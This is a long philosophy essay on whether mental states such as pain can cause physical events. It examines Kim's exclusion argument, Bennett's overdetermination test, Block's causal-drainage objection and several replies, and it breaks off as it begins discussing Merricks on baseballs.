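If neuron 2 is on and neuron 3 is off, switching neuron 1 on also brings M about. Concluding that neuron 1 causes M would repeat the mistake in the cookbook. The set of all three neurons fails the test, because M cannot be absent while all three are on. The condition seems to detect composition reliably only when we include enough of the parts.

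Craver and Bechtel could accept most of what Woodward says about the nerve cell. The voltage consists in a separation of charges across the membrane, not in the shapes of the channels. Those charges open a channel by pushing on its charged parts, so some components of the cell are acting on another. The voltage belongs to the whole membrane and affects a channel in it, but doesn't affect what the voltage itself consists in. Woodward calls this downward causation, while Craver and Bechtel would probably say that all the causes are at one level, so they disagree about this case mainly over what to count as a level.

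Woodward adds that a higher-level variable is a cause only if its value has the same effect however the parts realize it. Many arrangements of ions give the same voltage, and which arrangement the cell is in makes little difference to the overall shape of the nerve impulse. He claims only that we lose nothing by mentioning the voltage instead of the ions, not that the voltage gives a better explanation.

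He thinks the same reasoning applies well beyond single cells. A low-ranking monkey that moves to a less competitive troop may rise in rank, and we can then see whether its serotonin rises too. A drug that raises its serotonin can also raise its rank. In a stirred fluid, eddies several metres across pass their motion to smaller and smaller eddies until, at a scale of about a millimetre, the motion turns into heat. This takes time, so the large eddies are not acting on the parts that make them up at that moment.

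### Symons and Heil on what a structure does to its parts

Symons (2002), in *Emergence and Reflexive Downward Causation*, answers Kim by describing emergent properties in terms of how structural relations affect the causal powers of the parts. If being in a structure changes what a part can do, the powers of the whole need not come from powers the parts already had. Symons (2015), in *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability, and Strongly Emergent Properties*, gives two examples. People are more likely to become violent in a crowd than alone. In current physics, quarks exist only in combination with other quarks, so what a quark is seems to depend on its relations to others.

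The crowd example doesn't require a whole to act on its parts. Suppose a woman starts throwing stones once thirty other people have done so. She is responding to those thirty people, not to a crowd that includes her. The philosopher Mario Bunge, whom Hodgson quotes, thought this was true in general and that there are only "actions of some components upon others". Quarks are a harder case because we cannot compare a quark in a group with a quark on its own, but even there each quark might depend on the others and not on a whole that includes it.

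Symons also argues that physicalists who rule out emergence have to assume that the parts contain, from the beginning, everything they could do in combination. He compares such parts to Leibniz's monads, which never interact but each contain a representation of everything else. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, comes close to accepting this assumption. He proposes that particles have latent powers, which they exercise only when they combine in certain ways, and concludes that delayed downward causation poses no problem.

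John Heil accepts something similar in *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023). In a passage that *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss* quotes, he agrees that molecules in a collection behave in ways they would not behave outside it. But he thinks this is because they are "individually empowered as they are", not because the collection exerts a force on them.

This seems a small concession, since latent powers are not strange. Salt is soluble in water even if it never touches any. But Symons has a point about what physicalists are entitled to assume. It is an empirical question whether the laws we have tested on small groups of particles also cover everything that particles do in a brain, and defining "physical" generously cannot settle it.

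Heil says of cases like the wheel, "You have downward causal explanation, but not downward causation". He doesn't object to levels of description, organization or explanation, but he sees no reason to think that reality itself comes in levels. In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, he accuses emergentists of mistaking gaps in our explanations for gaps in reality.

Kim ended a 1999 paper with a similar proposal. We could treat levels as levels of vocabulary, so that an explanation is "downward" when it describes a cause in higher-level terms and its effect in lower-level terms. The cause would then be a single event that we could also describe in lower-level terms. Kim thought this might be all we need.

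*Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss* compares downward causation to centrifugal force, which physicists do not count as a real force but which nobody inside a centrifuge can ignore. The comparison helps because Heil does not deny that the wheel's rolling matters. If the rolling is the interaction of the molecules, it has the same effects as that interaction. We can say the same of pain only if pain is the interaction of neurons rather than a by-product of it.

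### What pain can still cause

The sprained-ankle example only requires the woman's pain to make her walk to the freezer, not to act on the neurons it depends on at that moment. Her steps come after the pain and are not part of it. Pain and walking also pass Woodward's test, since she could be in pain and lie still, or walk to the freezer without pain. The arguments about overlap and circularity therefore don't apply to most of what we ordinarily mean by mental causation.

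The objection does count against the idea that a conscious state controls the nerve impulses that make it up, which is one way to read Sperry. Someone can still change her own brain by breathing slowly to calm herself, but the change takes several seconds, and the calmer state that follows is not part of her decision to breathe slowly.

If pain does consist in neural activity, her walk to the freezer is a mechanistically mediated effect of her pain. The neural activity that makes up her pain triggers other neural activity, which makes her muscles contract, and these contractions are part of the walk.

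Some people will doubt that any mechanism could explain how pain feels. Craver and Bechtel discuss a similar doubt about the film character Charles Foster Kane, who loses his mother and his sled as a boy and says "Rosebud" as he dies. A sceptic might say that no account of Kane's neurons could explain what the memory means to him. Craver and Bechtel reply that this sceptic no longer places the memory at a higher mechanistic level than the neurons. If the memory does not consist in neural activity, the two are distinct, and the fact that composition is not causation does not prevent the memory from affecting neurons.

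Emergentists can escape the objection in this way, but only by giving up the comparison with wheels.

None of this settles whether the pain has its effects because it hurts. *Mental Causation without Downward Causation* finds problems with treating a cause's mental and physical properties either as partial causes or as overdetermining its effect. It also notes that some non-reductive views deny that these properties compete. Craver and Bechtel do not address this question, because they assume that there are higher-level causes.

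## The exclusion argument against mental causes

Kim's best-known argument applies to the woman's walk to the freezer, although the objection that composition is not causation does not. He held that the neural activity on which a pain depends is enough to cause whatever the pain seems to cause, which leaves the pain with no causal role. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument or the supervenience argument. Kim worked on it for more than two decades and gave a late version in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

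Kim's diagram has four events at the corners of a rectangle. M, at the top left, now stands for the woman's pain rather than the state of the three neurons, and M\*, at the top right, is her decision a moment later to fetch some ice. Below M and M\* are their bases, the neural activity P and P\*. The vertical sides represent supervenience, which holds at a single moment, and the horizontal sides represent causation, which takes time. An arrow along the bottom runs from P to P\*. Kim asks whether M can also cause M\*, which would add an arrow along the top, or P\*, which would add a diagonal one.

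The argument has five premises:

- *Supervenience:* every mental event has a physical base that guarantees it.
- *Irreducibility:* mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
- *Closure:* every physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
- *Exclusion:* no event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.
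- *No systematic overdetermination:* the effects of mental events are not routinely overdetermined.

Kim assumes that M causes M\* and derives a contradiction. Steps 1 to 3 are stage one, and the rest are stage two.

1. M causes M\*. (Assumption)
2. M\* has a physical base, P\*. (Supervenience)
3. M can cause M\* only by causing P\*, so M causes P\*. (From 1 and 2)
4. M has a physical base, P. (Supervenience)
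5. P is a sufficient cause of P\*. (Closure, or 3 and 4)
6. M is not P. (Irreducibility)
7. M and P do not overdetermine P\*. (No systematic overdetermination)
8. So M does not cause P\*, which contradicts step 3. (Exclusion, with 5, 6 and 7)

*The Downward Causation Argument against Emergentism* (2023) quotes Kim as writing that P has "an excellent claim to be a cause of P\*", displacing M.

Step 5 can be supported in two ways because Kim gave two versions of stage two. In the first, P guarantees M and M is enough for P\*, so P is enough for P\*. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, point out that this version does not need closure, although Kim cites it. In the second, closure alone ensures that P\* has some physical cause at the time of the pain, whether or not that cause is the pain's base.

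If P\* is a muscle contraction rather than the base of a thought, we can skip steps 1 and 2 and start by assuming that the pain causes the contraction. The argument about the trip to the freezer therefore depends only on stage two.

### Causing a thought by causing its base

Kim supports step 3 by asking why the woman decided to fetch ice. One answer is that her ankle hurt. Another is that P\* occurred, which guaranteed the decision regardless of what had happened earlier. Kim saw a tension between these answers and named it after Jonathan Edwards, who held that earlier moments make no difference to later ones. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, illustrates the idea with a drawing of Bugs Bunny eating a carrot. The lines on the page are enough to make it that picture, whoever drew them. To remove the tension, Kim says that the pain caused the decision by causing P\*.

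Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see why the two answers should seem to compete. They have a point, since we can explain a picture both by its lines and by the artist who drew them. But the artist made the picture by drawing the lines, which is all that step 3 requires. Gibbons (2006) similarly argues that we cannot persuade other people by telepathy and have to make a noise or point at something, and that changing our own minds involves the brain in the same way.

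Some philosophers, whom Moore calls autonomists, hold that mental events have no physical effects but still cause other mental events. In Moore's example, Marvin believes that his gecko has died, feels sad and cries. Autonomists say that the belief causes the sadness but only physical events cause the tears. Kim can answer with the broader principle that nothing has two complete sources, causal or otherwise, unless it is overdetermined. That principle seems too strong, because the artist and the lines would then compete. Even if the autonomists are right, the pain of the woman with the sprained ankle could lead her to decide to get up, but the decision could not move her legs.

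### The evidence for closure

Closure allows a physical event to have a mental cause as well as a sufficient physical one. In a passage that Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) quote, Kim says that if we trace the causes of a physical event, "we need never go outside the physical domain". He avoided the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes, because he thought it would rule out distinct mental causes before the argument had begun. Closure also does not require determinism, since philosophers who believe in chance can say that earlier physical events fix the probability of each later one.

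One argument for closure comes from conservation laws, and Leibniz used a version of it against Descartes. According to Leibniz, Descartes thought that the mind could steer the "animal spirits" (fine particles in the nerves) without changing the total quantity of motion. Suppose a particle of mass *m* moves east at speed *v*, and the mind turns it north without changing its speed. Its mass times its speed is still *mv*. But momentum has a direction, and the particle's eastward momentum has fallen from *mv* to zero while its northward momentum has risen from zero to *mv*. Unless some other physical thing recoils, the total momentum of the physical world has changed, which Leibniz held to be impossible.

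This argument is less decisive than it looks, because momentum stays constant only in a system that nothing outside acts on, and a dualist can reply that a brain with a mind acting on it is not such a system. Physiology provides better evidence for closure. Scientists have traced nerve signals and muscle contractions in great detail without finding a step at which a nerve cell does something that its physical circumstances don't explain. Moore quotes David Papineau's verdict that closure is "fully established". That goes a little far, since nobody has followed every cell in a living brain through a decision, and a few philosophers, such as Nancy Cartwright, doubt that the laws we test in laboratories cover everything outside them. But all the evidence so far supports closure.

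*Causal Stance* (2026) raises a different doubt, that "physical causal closure" has no definition in the language of physics. Physical laws relate the state of a system at one time to its state at another, and the word "cause" does not appear in them. We could restate closure in terms physicists could recognize, as the claim that earlier physical states and the laws fix later physical states, or their probabilities. But that claim doesn't mention causes, so it could not by itself show that a pain is not a cause. The argument would have to rely entirely on the exclusion principle for that conclusion.

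Closure of the physical is also different from closure of the *lowest level* of the physical, though the two are easily confused. The mass of Kim's falling vase is a physical property, although no molecule in the vase has that mass, so closure as Kim states it allows the vase's mass to be a physical cause. A stricter principle, on which every physical event has a sufficient cause among the smallest particles, would need separate evidence, and it would threaten the causal role of neurons firing as much as that of pain. Erasmus Mayr defends higher-level causes against Kim. Glennan, in *Philosophical and Scientific Perspectives on Downward Causation*, reports that Mayr distinguishes a causal power from the process of change in which a thing exercises it. Mayr argues that the higher-level power can be causally relevant even if the process supervenes on smaller events.

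Pointing out the slide helps people who think of pain as a physical property of a whole person or brain, as mass is a physical property of a whole vase. They can accept closure and add that the pain may be one of the physical causes it requires. If pain is not a physical property at any level, however, Kim needs only the weaker principle to show that it competes with a physical cause.

### Firing squads

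When two members of a firing squad hit the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, they overdetermine his death. Kim thought it absurd to say that pain and neural activity overdetermine a limb's movement in this way. In 1989 he wrote that if they did, the pain could have moved the limb even without the neural activity, perhaps by a "telekinetic" route. The movement would then have had no physical cause, which would also violate closure.

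The number of cases is also a problem. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley 2002) distinguishes occasional from systematic overdetermination. Lightning and faulty wiring might occasionally both start the same fire, but if every action anyone has ever performed had two independent causes that happened to coincide, we would want to know why.

But a pain and its base are not independent, so their occurring together is no coincidence. Kim agreed in 2005 that, because of supervenience, this is not a genuine case of overdetermination. This supports step 7 but creates a difficulty for step 8, because the dependence that makes pain and neural activity unlike two bullets may also allow both to be causes.

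Karen Bennett set out to explain why it does, in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003). Her test for overdetermination, which Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, restates, uses two conditionals. If M and P overdetermine an effect E, both of these must be true:

- *O1:* if M had happened without P, E would still have happened.
- *O2:* if P had happened without M, E would still have happened.

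They must also be true in more than a trivial way. Philosophers usually count "if *A* had happened, *B* would have happened" as true when *A* is impossible, but only *vacuously* true, since it tells us nothing about *B*. The test gives sensible results in ordinary cases:

| Case | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two bullets, each enough to kill | True | True |
| Two people push a car that neither could move alone | False | False |
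| M is a real cause and P is a bystander | True | False |
| M and P are the same event under two names | Vacuous | Vacuous |

For a physicalist, O2 is either vacuous or false in cases of mental causation, depending on what P includes. If P is the complete base of the pain, meaning everything in the brain and surroundings that the pain requires, then P could not have happened without M, so O2 is vacuous. If P is only the firing of some C-fibres, it could have happened without pain, for instance in a laboratory dish. But C-fibres firing in a dish would not make anyone pull their hand away from a stove, so O2 is false. Either way, the effect is not overdetermined.

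Dualists cannot say this, according to Bennett. If pain is tied to neural activity only by a law of nature, we can imagine the law failing once, so that the C-fibres fire as usual in a normal body but no pain follows. Nothing physical has changed, so by closure the hand still jerks back. O2 is then non-vacuously true. O1 is also true for a dualist who thinks the pain is sufficient for the movement. Dualists who want mental causes must therefore accept overdetermination or give up closure. Bennett thinks that replacing production with counterfactual dependence as their account of causation does not help them.

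Martin Jones proposed a counterexample to the test. Billy and Suzy form a firing squad, but Billy doesn't want to be the only killer. He aims at the victim only after Suzy has fired, and he fires into the air if she doesn't. He is standing closer, so the two bullets arrive together. The death looks overdetermined, but if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. Bennett replies that we should consider Billy's firing *at the victim*, or some later pair of events. That seems right, since the two bullet strikes easily pass the test.

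A more serious difficulty is that Bennett needs the conditions under which neural firing brings pain to match the conditions under which it moves the body. Her stove example is awkward for her because the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface runs through the spinal cord and can begin before any pain. If something blocked the signal on its way to the brain, the hand would still jerk back, but nothing would hurt. Bennett can answer that pain does not cause the reflex, so this is not a case of mental causation. But the example still shows that the two sets of conditions can differ, and she has to assume that they match in the case of the woman with the sprained ankle who gets up for ice.

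Bennett acknowledges that passing the test would not prove that pain causes anything either. It would show only that we can accept pain as a cause without treating pain and its physical base like two bullets that are each enough to kill the victim.

### Whether one sufficient cause excludes another

Kim described the exclusion principle as "virtually an analytic truth with not much content", meaning that it is true almost by definition. Árnadóttir and Crane, in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, think he confused it with a weaker principle. It is nearly true by definition that an event with two *independently* sufficient causes is overdetermined, but Kim's principle covers any two *distinct* causes, which need not be independent.

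In some cases, two things seem to cause one effect without overdetermining it. If you set a hammer down on soft clay and its head makes a dent, the hammer and its head each made the dent, although they are different objects. Many philosophers also think that a statue is distinct from the lump of copper it consists of, because the lump could survive being hammered flat and the statue could not. If the statue has a volume of one litre and we lower it into a full tub, the statue and the lump each push out one litre of water, but only one litre spills in total.

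A defender of Kim could say that these causes are not sufficient, since a hammer dents clay only if the clay is soft. Árnadóttir and Crane reply that hardly any cause is sufficient without the right circumstances. Perhaps the entire state of the universe a moment earlier would be sufficient, but nobody means that by "the cause" of a dent. Beakley reaches a similar conclusion by asking what Kim meant by a "complete" cause. If a complete cause is the set of all factors that contribute to an effect, then by definition an effect can have only one. But pain might be one of those factors, so the fact that there is only one complete cause does not exclude pain.

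Kim's reason for the exclusion principle was that a higher-level property brings no additional causal powers. He wrote that to think otherwise was "tantamount to belief in magic". Árnadóttir and Crane agree that there are no additional powers, but they deny that the pain therefore causes nothing. If neural activity constitutes the pain, as the lump constitutes the statue, we should expect the pain to have no powers beyond those of the neural activity. The statue adds nothing to the lump's power to displace water, but it still displaces water. Insisting that a cause must add something assumes that constituted things are not causes, which is what Kim was supposed to prove.

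Árnadóttir and Crane are right that the principle needs an argument, but their examples will not persuade everyone. Someone who thinks that causes must produce their effects can say that the head made the dent and that we credit the hammer because the head is part of it. Someone else may deny that the statue and the lump are two things. The reply also works only if pain depends on neurons at least as closely as a statue depends on its copper. Árnadóttir and Crane themselves say that the relation must not be like that of smoke to fire, and it is still disputed whether the felt quality of pain meets this condition.

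### How many events are there?

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find a gap between steps 6 and 8. Irreducibility is a premise about properties, so it establishes only that *being in pain* and *having these neurons fire* are different properties. The exclusion principle is about events, so Kim can apply it only if the woman's pain and the firing of her neurons are two events. Davidson held that one event can have both properties.

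Without a further premise, the argument therefore implies instead that the pain and the neural firing are the same event. Both cause P\*, they do not overdetermine it, and only overdetermined events have two distinct sufficient causes. This is Davidson's thesis that mental causes are physical events, but it no longer depends on his controversial assumption that every cause falls under a strict law.

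Kim can fill the gap with his own account of events, on which different properties always make different events. But this account rules out the Davidsonian view from the start, because nobody who accepts it can hold both that each pain is a neural event and that being in pain is not a neural property. Many non-reductive physicalists hold both. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim begs the question against these physicalists, and that his argument does not need its premises about causation and supervenience.

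They also doubt that Kim's account of events fits the exclusion principle. Brutus killed Caesar, and in doing so murdered him. Killing and murdering are different properties, since some killings are not murders, so on Kim's account there were two events. They happened at the same time and had many of the same effects, presumably including the senators' alarm. By the exclusion principle, the killing and the murder must have overdetermined that alarm. But they were not independent, because Brutus could not have murdered Caesar without killing him.

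Kim could reply that only some properties make events. He accepted that Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his stabbing Caesar with a knife were one event. But he never explained which properties make events, and he would need to count being in pain among them. In 1993 he suggested that mental properties might not make events, because so many different physical states can realize them.

This is a good objection to the argument as Kim states it, but it does little to defend Davidson's position. Kim thought he could restate the argument by asking in virtue of which of its properties an event had its effect. Even if the woman's pain and her neural firing are one event, we can ask whether that event sent her to the freezer because it hurt. Davidson rejected that question, but the soprano's song suggests that he shouldn't have. Non-reductive physicalists who accept Kim's view of events and say that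 neural activity realizes pain cannot object to the hidden premise.

### Identifying the mental with the physical

Kim responded to the argument by giving up irreducibility where he could. If being thirsty is having whatever state makes people seek water, and a certain neural state does that in humans, then a person's thirst on a given occasion is that neural state and has all of that state's effects, so there is no second cause for the neural state to exclude. Kim called this method functional reduction and applied it to beliefs and desires.

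It also answers the question about *because it hurts*, as long as the identification is complete. According to Glennan, Sophie Gibb argues that worries about whether a cause acts "as mental" or "as physical" disappear once we fully accept that the mental and the physical are identical. A property cannot matter under one name but not under another. Kim nonetheless worried, in a remark that Moore quotes, that identification "all but banishes the very mentality it was out to save".

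Kim held that *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, could not be functionally reduced, because two people could be alike in everything they do while colours looked different to them. Closer To Truth's *Kim's Supervenience* quotes him as writing that "if functional reduction doesn't work for qualia, nothing will". His own argument then required him to deny that qualia have any effects, except through the relations between them. A driver can stop at a red light because red looks different from green, but how either colour looks in itself makes no difference to her driving. Earley's *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* quotes Kim's conclusion that the intrinsic properties of qualia "make no causal difference and we won't miss them".

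This is easier to accept for colours than for pain. If Kim is right, the woman's pain can affect what she does by being stronger than it was a minute ago or by being different from an itch, but not by how it feels. Yet how it feels seemed to be her whole reason for getting the ice. Kim called his position physicalism "or something near enough", but it leaves out the causal role of how pain feels, which most people were trying to save.

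In a dispute over machine sentience, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept Kim's conclusion that a mental state must be identical with a physical state, but they take the physical state to be how a mind appears from outside, not something that fills a functional role. They infer that copying a brain's functions in another material would not copy its mind. They also conclude that current AI systems are not conscious, adding the premise that only living things that build and maintain themselves can have minds.

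### Denying closure or accepting epiphenomenalism

Descartes's followers can deny closure and say that some physical events have only mental causes, or that the physical causes are insufficient without mental ones. Bennett grants that this position is consistent. But it commits them to predicting that somewhere between the ankle and the freezer, a nerve cell does something that its physical circumstances do not account for, or does it more often than they make likely. Rigato's proposal about quantum events faced the same difficulty. Many present-day dualists, including Chalmers, prefer to keep closure.

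A dualist who keeps closure and rejects overdetermination has to accept epiphenomenalism. Jerry Fodor wrote that giving up mental causation would be "the end of the world". Epiphenomenalists reply that the world would look the same. The woman would still feel pain as she went to the freezer, and would only be wrong about why she went.

The most troubling objection to epiphenomenalism concerns what we can know about our own minds. Suppose the woman says, "My ankle hurts." Speaking is a physical event. If pains have no physical effects, her pain did not help to cause her words or any brain activity that led to them. If her belief that she is in pain depends on her brain, the pain did not help to cause that belief either. It seems she would have believed and said the same things if she had felt nothing. Similarly, experience would have had no part in causing an epiphenomenalist's books about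 experience. Philosophers call this the problem of *self-stultification*, because the theory seems to undermine anyone's grounds for believing it.

William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, replies that we can know about something that does not cause our belief if the two are reliably connected. On his view, a neural event causes both the woman's pain and her report of it. She would not have made the report without that neural event, and the event always causes pain, so it is no accident that her report is true. Similarly, a forecaster can know today that a storm is coming tomorrow, although the storm has not caused the belief, because the falling pressure is connected with both.

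Robinson's reply explains how the woman's report of pain could be reliable. But the forecaster is entitled to rely on the pressure because people have compared barometer readings with many storms. Nobody can compare reports of pain with pains in this way, because on this theory the neural event, not the pain, causes every record of the pain, including the memory of it. An epiphenomenalist may answer that the woman doesn't need to check, because she feels her pain rather than inferring it. That is plausible while she is feeling it, but it is harder to see how the feeling could give her a reason to believe anything if the belief would have formed in the same way without it.

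## Whether exclusion would strip every whole of its effects

Very little in Kim's argument depends on minds. Suppose that M is the beating of a heart instead of a pain, and that P is the motion of the molecules in the heart's muscle. The beating supervenes on the motion but doesn't seem identical with it, since a heart made of other molecules could beat in the same way. The motion of the molecules also seems to be enough to move the blood. By the exclusion principle, the beating then does not help move the blood. By the same reasoning, cells, rocks and rolling wheels would have no effects.

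Almost nobody believes that hearts have no effects, so many philosophers conclude that the exclusion argument goes wrong somewhere. This *generalization objection* uses the comparison with wholes and parts to defend mental causation. Wholes have effects even though they supervene on their parts, so we shouldn't trust an argument about pain that would also deny the effects of wholes. The objection doesn't identify the faulty premise, though, and it works only if every premise is as plausible for hearts as for pains. Kim thought that the irreducibility premise was less plausible for hearts.

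### Block's drain

Block gave the best-known version in 2003. Socrates' pain supervenes on the neurological properties of his brain, which supervene on its biochemical properties. Those supervene on its atomic properties, and those on the properties of its elementary particles. Let H be a property at any of these levels and L its base at the next level down. Kim's reasoning then runs as follows:

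1. Suppose H is a sufficient cause of some effect.
2. L guarantees H, so L is a sufficient cause of the effect too.
3. H and L are distinct, and they do not overdetermine the effect.
4. By the exclusion principle, H and L cannot both be sufficient causes. So H is not a cause after all.

If there is a lowest level, the reasoning stops there, because nothing lies below it to serve as L. So elementary particles would have effects, but hearts would not. If every level has another below it, the reasoning applies to all of them, and nothing would cause anything. Kim himself described this outcome as causal powers draining "away into a bottomless pit".

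The argument does not require L to be a cause in fact. The assumption that H is a cause implies that L is one too, and that is enough for the contradiction. This answers the objection that a level without effects of its own cannot deprive the level above it of anything. Block allows for doubts of this sort about reasoning with infinitely many levels.

### Whether matter has a bottom level

Nobody knows whether matter has a bottom level. The Standard Model of particle physics treats quarks, electrons and a few other kinds of particle as having no parts, and no experiment has found parts in them. But Block cites physicists who expect a deeper theory to replace the Standard Model. He also cites the Nobel laureate Hans Dehmelt, who suggested that the series of smaller particles might never end. A deeper theory could still have a bottom level.

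Block's argument requires only that we don't know whether matter has a bottom level. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using Kim's exclusion argument. If that argument is valid, cancer causes death only if matter has a bottom level. Physicists have not established that it does, so the lawyer argues that the company owes nothing because nobody has established that cancer kills. We would reject this defence, and Block thinks we should also reject the exclusion principle.

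The lawyer could also have pointed out that cancer has killed nobody if the world began five seconds ago. Block replies that only a sceptic would raise that possibility, whereas the structure of matter is a real question in physics. Before the atomic theory, many educated people believed that matter was infinitely divisible, and this gave them no reason to doubt that diseases kill.

A defender of exclusion could reverse the lawyer's argument: cancer kills, so if the exclusion principle is true, matter must have a bottom level. The inference is valid, but it would settle a question in particle physics without an experiment, which is a good reason to distrust the principle. Block's objection would also survive if physicists did find a bottom level, because hearts would still lose their effects to particles, which is nearly as hard to believe.

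### Kim on an object and its properties

Kim anticipated the problem in *Mind in a Physical World* and defended his answers again in 2003. One answer relies on his distinction between levels, which rank objects, and orders, which rank the properties of one object. Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, and these are all properties of Socrates, as are his pain and its neural base. Kim concluded that exclusion concerns properties of a single object, so it doesn't transfer causal powers from Socrates to his cells or from a table to its atoms.

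Block grants that this stops causal power from draining from people to particles, but he calls it a "Pyrrhic victory". Socrates also has biochemical properties and the property of having particles in a certain arrangement. His pain could lose its effects to his neural properties, which could lose them to his biochemical properties, and so on, without any causal power leaving Socrates. Kim conceded that exclusion between the properties of one object remained a problem.

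Bliss and Fernandez, in *Does the supervenience argument generalize?*, distinguish three readings of the generalization objection and find only some of them plausible. They attribute the objection's ambiguity to picturing the world as a hierarchy. The dispute over Socrates supports them, because Kim is right about large and small objects and Block is right about properties.

### Micro-based properties

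Kim's more important answer uses the idea of a *micro-based property*, which is the property of consisting of non-overlapping parts *a*₁, …, *aₙ* that have properties *P*₁, …, *Pₙ* respectively and stand in a relation *R*. For example, a ten-kilogram table might have the property of consisting of a six-kilogram top fixed to four one-kilogram legs. This property belongs to the table, not to any of its parts, and it gives the table powers that the parts lack. When the table stands on a carpet, each leg presses down with a force of about 25 newtons, whereas a leg standing by itself would press with only about 10.

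Kim held that a micro-based property does not compete with the arrangement of the parts, because it is identical with that arrangement. Similarly, if water is H₂O, water dissolves whatever H₂O dissolves. According to *Kim's toppling house of cards*, Noordhof objects that the arrangement pre-empts the micro-based property, just as Kim thought neural activity pre-empts pain. Noordhof would be right if the arrangement and the micro-based property were two properties, but a property cannot pre-empt itself.

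This answer therefore depends entirely on identity, as Block also observes. Identity blocks step 3 of the drainage argument, which requires H and L to be distinct. It would help even in a world without a bottom level, provided that each level's properties were identical with arrangements at the next level down.

The answer protects only some mental properties. Kim's functional reduction identifies a thought with a physiological property. On Block's reading, that property is micro-based, so it has effects. But Kim exempted the feeling of pain from the reduction, so its physiological base excludes it as a cause and still has effects itself. If Kim is right, the generalization objection fails, because the feeling of pain, unlike the beating of a heart, is irreducible.

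### Properties with more than one composition

Block replies that many large-scale properties can have more than one composition. Another ten-kilogram table might consist of five two-kilogram parts, so weighing ten kilograms cannot be the same property as having a six-kilogram part and four one-kilogram parts. If the properties are different, step 3 is true again and the table's mass has no effects.

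Block's examples include jade, which can be either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite, and rigidity. Rigid objects obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum whether they are made of diamond, which is a crystal, or glass, which is not. He also imagines a mirror image of a normal brain. Its neurons would obey the same laws as ours, but its molecules would be mirror images too and might react differently to the same pill.

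Kim usually dealt with such cases by splitting the higher-level property. In 1992 he considered the generalization that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Even if this holds for humans, he saw no reason to expect it to hold for Martians with differently wired brains. Human pain and Martian pain might have no more in common than nephrite and jadeite. Block calls this the *fragmentation strategy* and thinks it suits rigidity badly. Diamond and glass differ in how they deform and break, but as long as they stay rigid they obey a single law of motion, which Kim would have to replace with two.

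Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, sides with Kim. On this view, terms such as "jade" and "hurricane" are convenient ways to group things that differ physically, and levels of reality are only levels of description. This is plausible for jade but less so for rigidity, since spinning diamonds and spinning glass balls would behave alike however we grouped them.

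Kim could better reply that weighing ten kilograms may well be identical with *having parts whose masses add up to ten kilograms*, though not with any one list of parts. Both tables have this property, and it involves only parts and their masses. Similarly, an object is rigid if its parts keep the same distances from one another, which is true of both diamond and glass. In the three-neuron example, M is having at least two neurons on. This reply loosens Kim's definition, which gives a particular property for each part, but it preserves the identity.

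Multiple realization therefore doesn't deprive a property of its effects if its different bases share something that we can describe in terms of the parts. Nobody has yet found a neural feature that people and octopuses share when and only when they are in pain. If there is one, pain could keep its effects in the same way as rigidity. If human and octopus pain share only a causal role, Kim's approach treats them as two separate properties, each with its own effects. If they share only a feeling that can't be defined by a causal role, Kim's argument implies that the feeling has no effects.

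### Campbell on effects within one level

In *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, Campbell (2015) tries to prevent causal drainage at stage one of Kim's argument, where Kim concluded that a higher-level cause can have a higher-level effect only by affecting the level below. One of Kim's examples was a lump of bronze. Its microscopic structure is enough to make it yellow now, whatever happened earlier, so its colour a moment ago seems irrelevant. Kim compared this to Edwards's world, which God recreates at each moment.

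Campbell finds the comparison misleading. God's act and the earlier state of the world would both be causes of the present state, so it makes sense to think of them as competitors. But the structure of the bronze does not cause its colour, so that example has only one cause.

Kim also held that one event cannot have two complete and *independent* explanations. Campbell argues that the two explanations of the colour are not independent, because the earlier colour supervenes on the earlier structure, which causes the present structure, which fixes the present colour. If we can accept both explanations, wholes might affect other wholes without affecting anything smaller, and stage two would have nothing to exclude.

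Campbell is right that Kim's argument for stage one is weak. But hearts still seem to have effects at lower levels, since it would be very strange if a heart moved a litre of blood without moving any of the molecules in it. Campbell acknowledges that this defence is not available to non-reductive physicalists, because they accept that mental events have physical effects.

### Corry's dilemma

Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, objects to stage two. In step 2 of the drainage argument, L is said to cause the effect because L guarantees H and H causes the effect. This inference is valid if a cause is just something that is enough for its effect, given the laws of nature. But the exclusion principle is false of causes in that sense.

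Corry's counterexample is the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which a beam of particles passes through an uneven magnetic field. If the particles have a property called spin ½, the beam splits in two. Every particle with the mass of an electron also has spin ½, apparently by a law of nature, so having that mass is also enough for the beam to split. The two properties are distinct, but they don't overdetermine the split the way two bullets can overdetermine a death. Kim could exempt them from the exclusion principle because a law connects them, but then he would have to exempt pain and its physical base too.

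Perhaps causation is a stronger relation, such as production, that does obey the exclusion principle. Then step 2 fails, because L might guarantee something that produces the effect without L itself producing the effect. Corry concludes that no account of causation can support both step 2 and the exclusion principle.

The version of stage two that relies on closure avoids this dilemma. But the beating of a heart is already a physical cause, like the mass of Kim's falling vase, so to drain its powers Kim would need a stronger principle that traces causes to the individual objects of fundamental physics. Corry objects that this principle assumes emergentism is false. It also could not apply to Block's case, in which causal powers drain down through endless levels, because a world without a bottom level has no fundamental objects.

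Corry's dilemma is a good reason to doubt that causal powers drain from hearts to molecules and on to particles. It does less to defend the causal powers of pain, because Corry accepts that non-reductive physicalists who are not emergentists will usually grant the stronger principle. These physicalists still have to show that the exclusion principle is false or does not apply to pain and its base.

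### Merricks on baseballs

Trenton Merricks accepts the conclusion that Block finds absurd, at least for lifeless objects. In *Objects and Persons* (2001), he argues that there are no baseballs. He describes atoms as "arranged baseballwise" if they have the properties and relations that would make them compose a baseball, supposing that baseballs existed. Árnadóttir, in *Overdetermination and Elimination*, sets out his reasoning, which comes to this:

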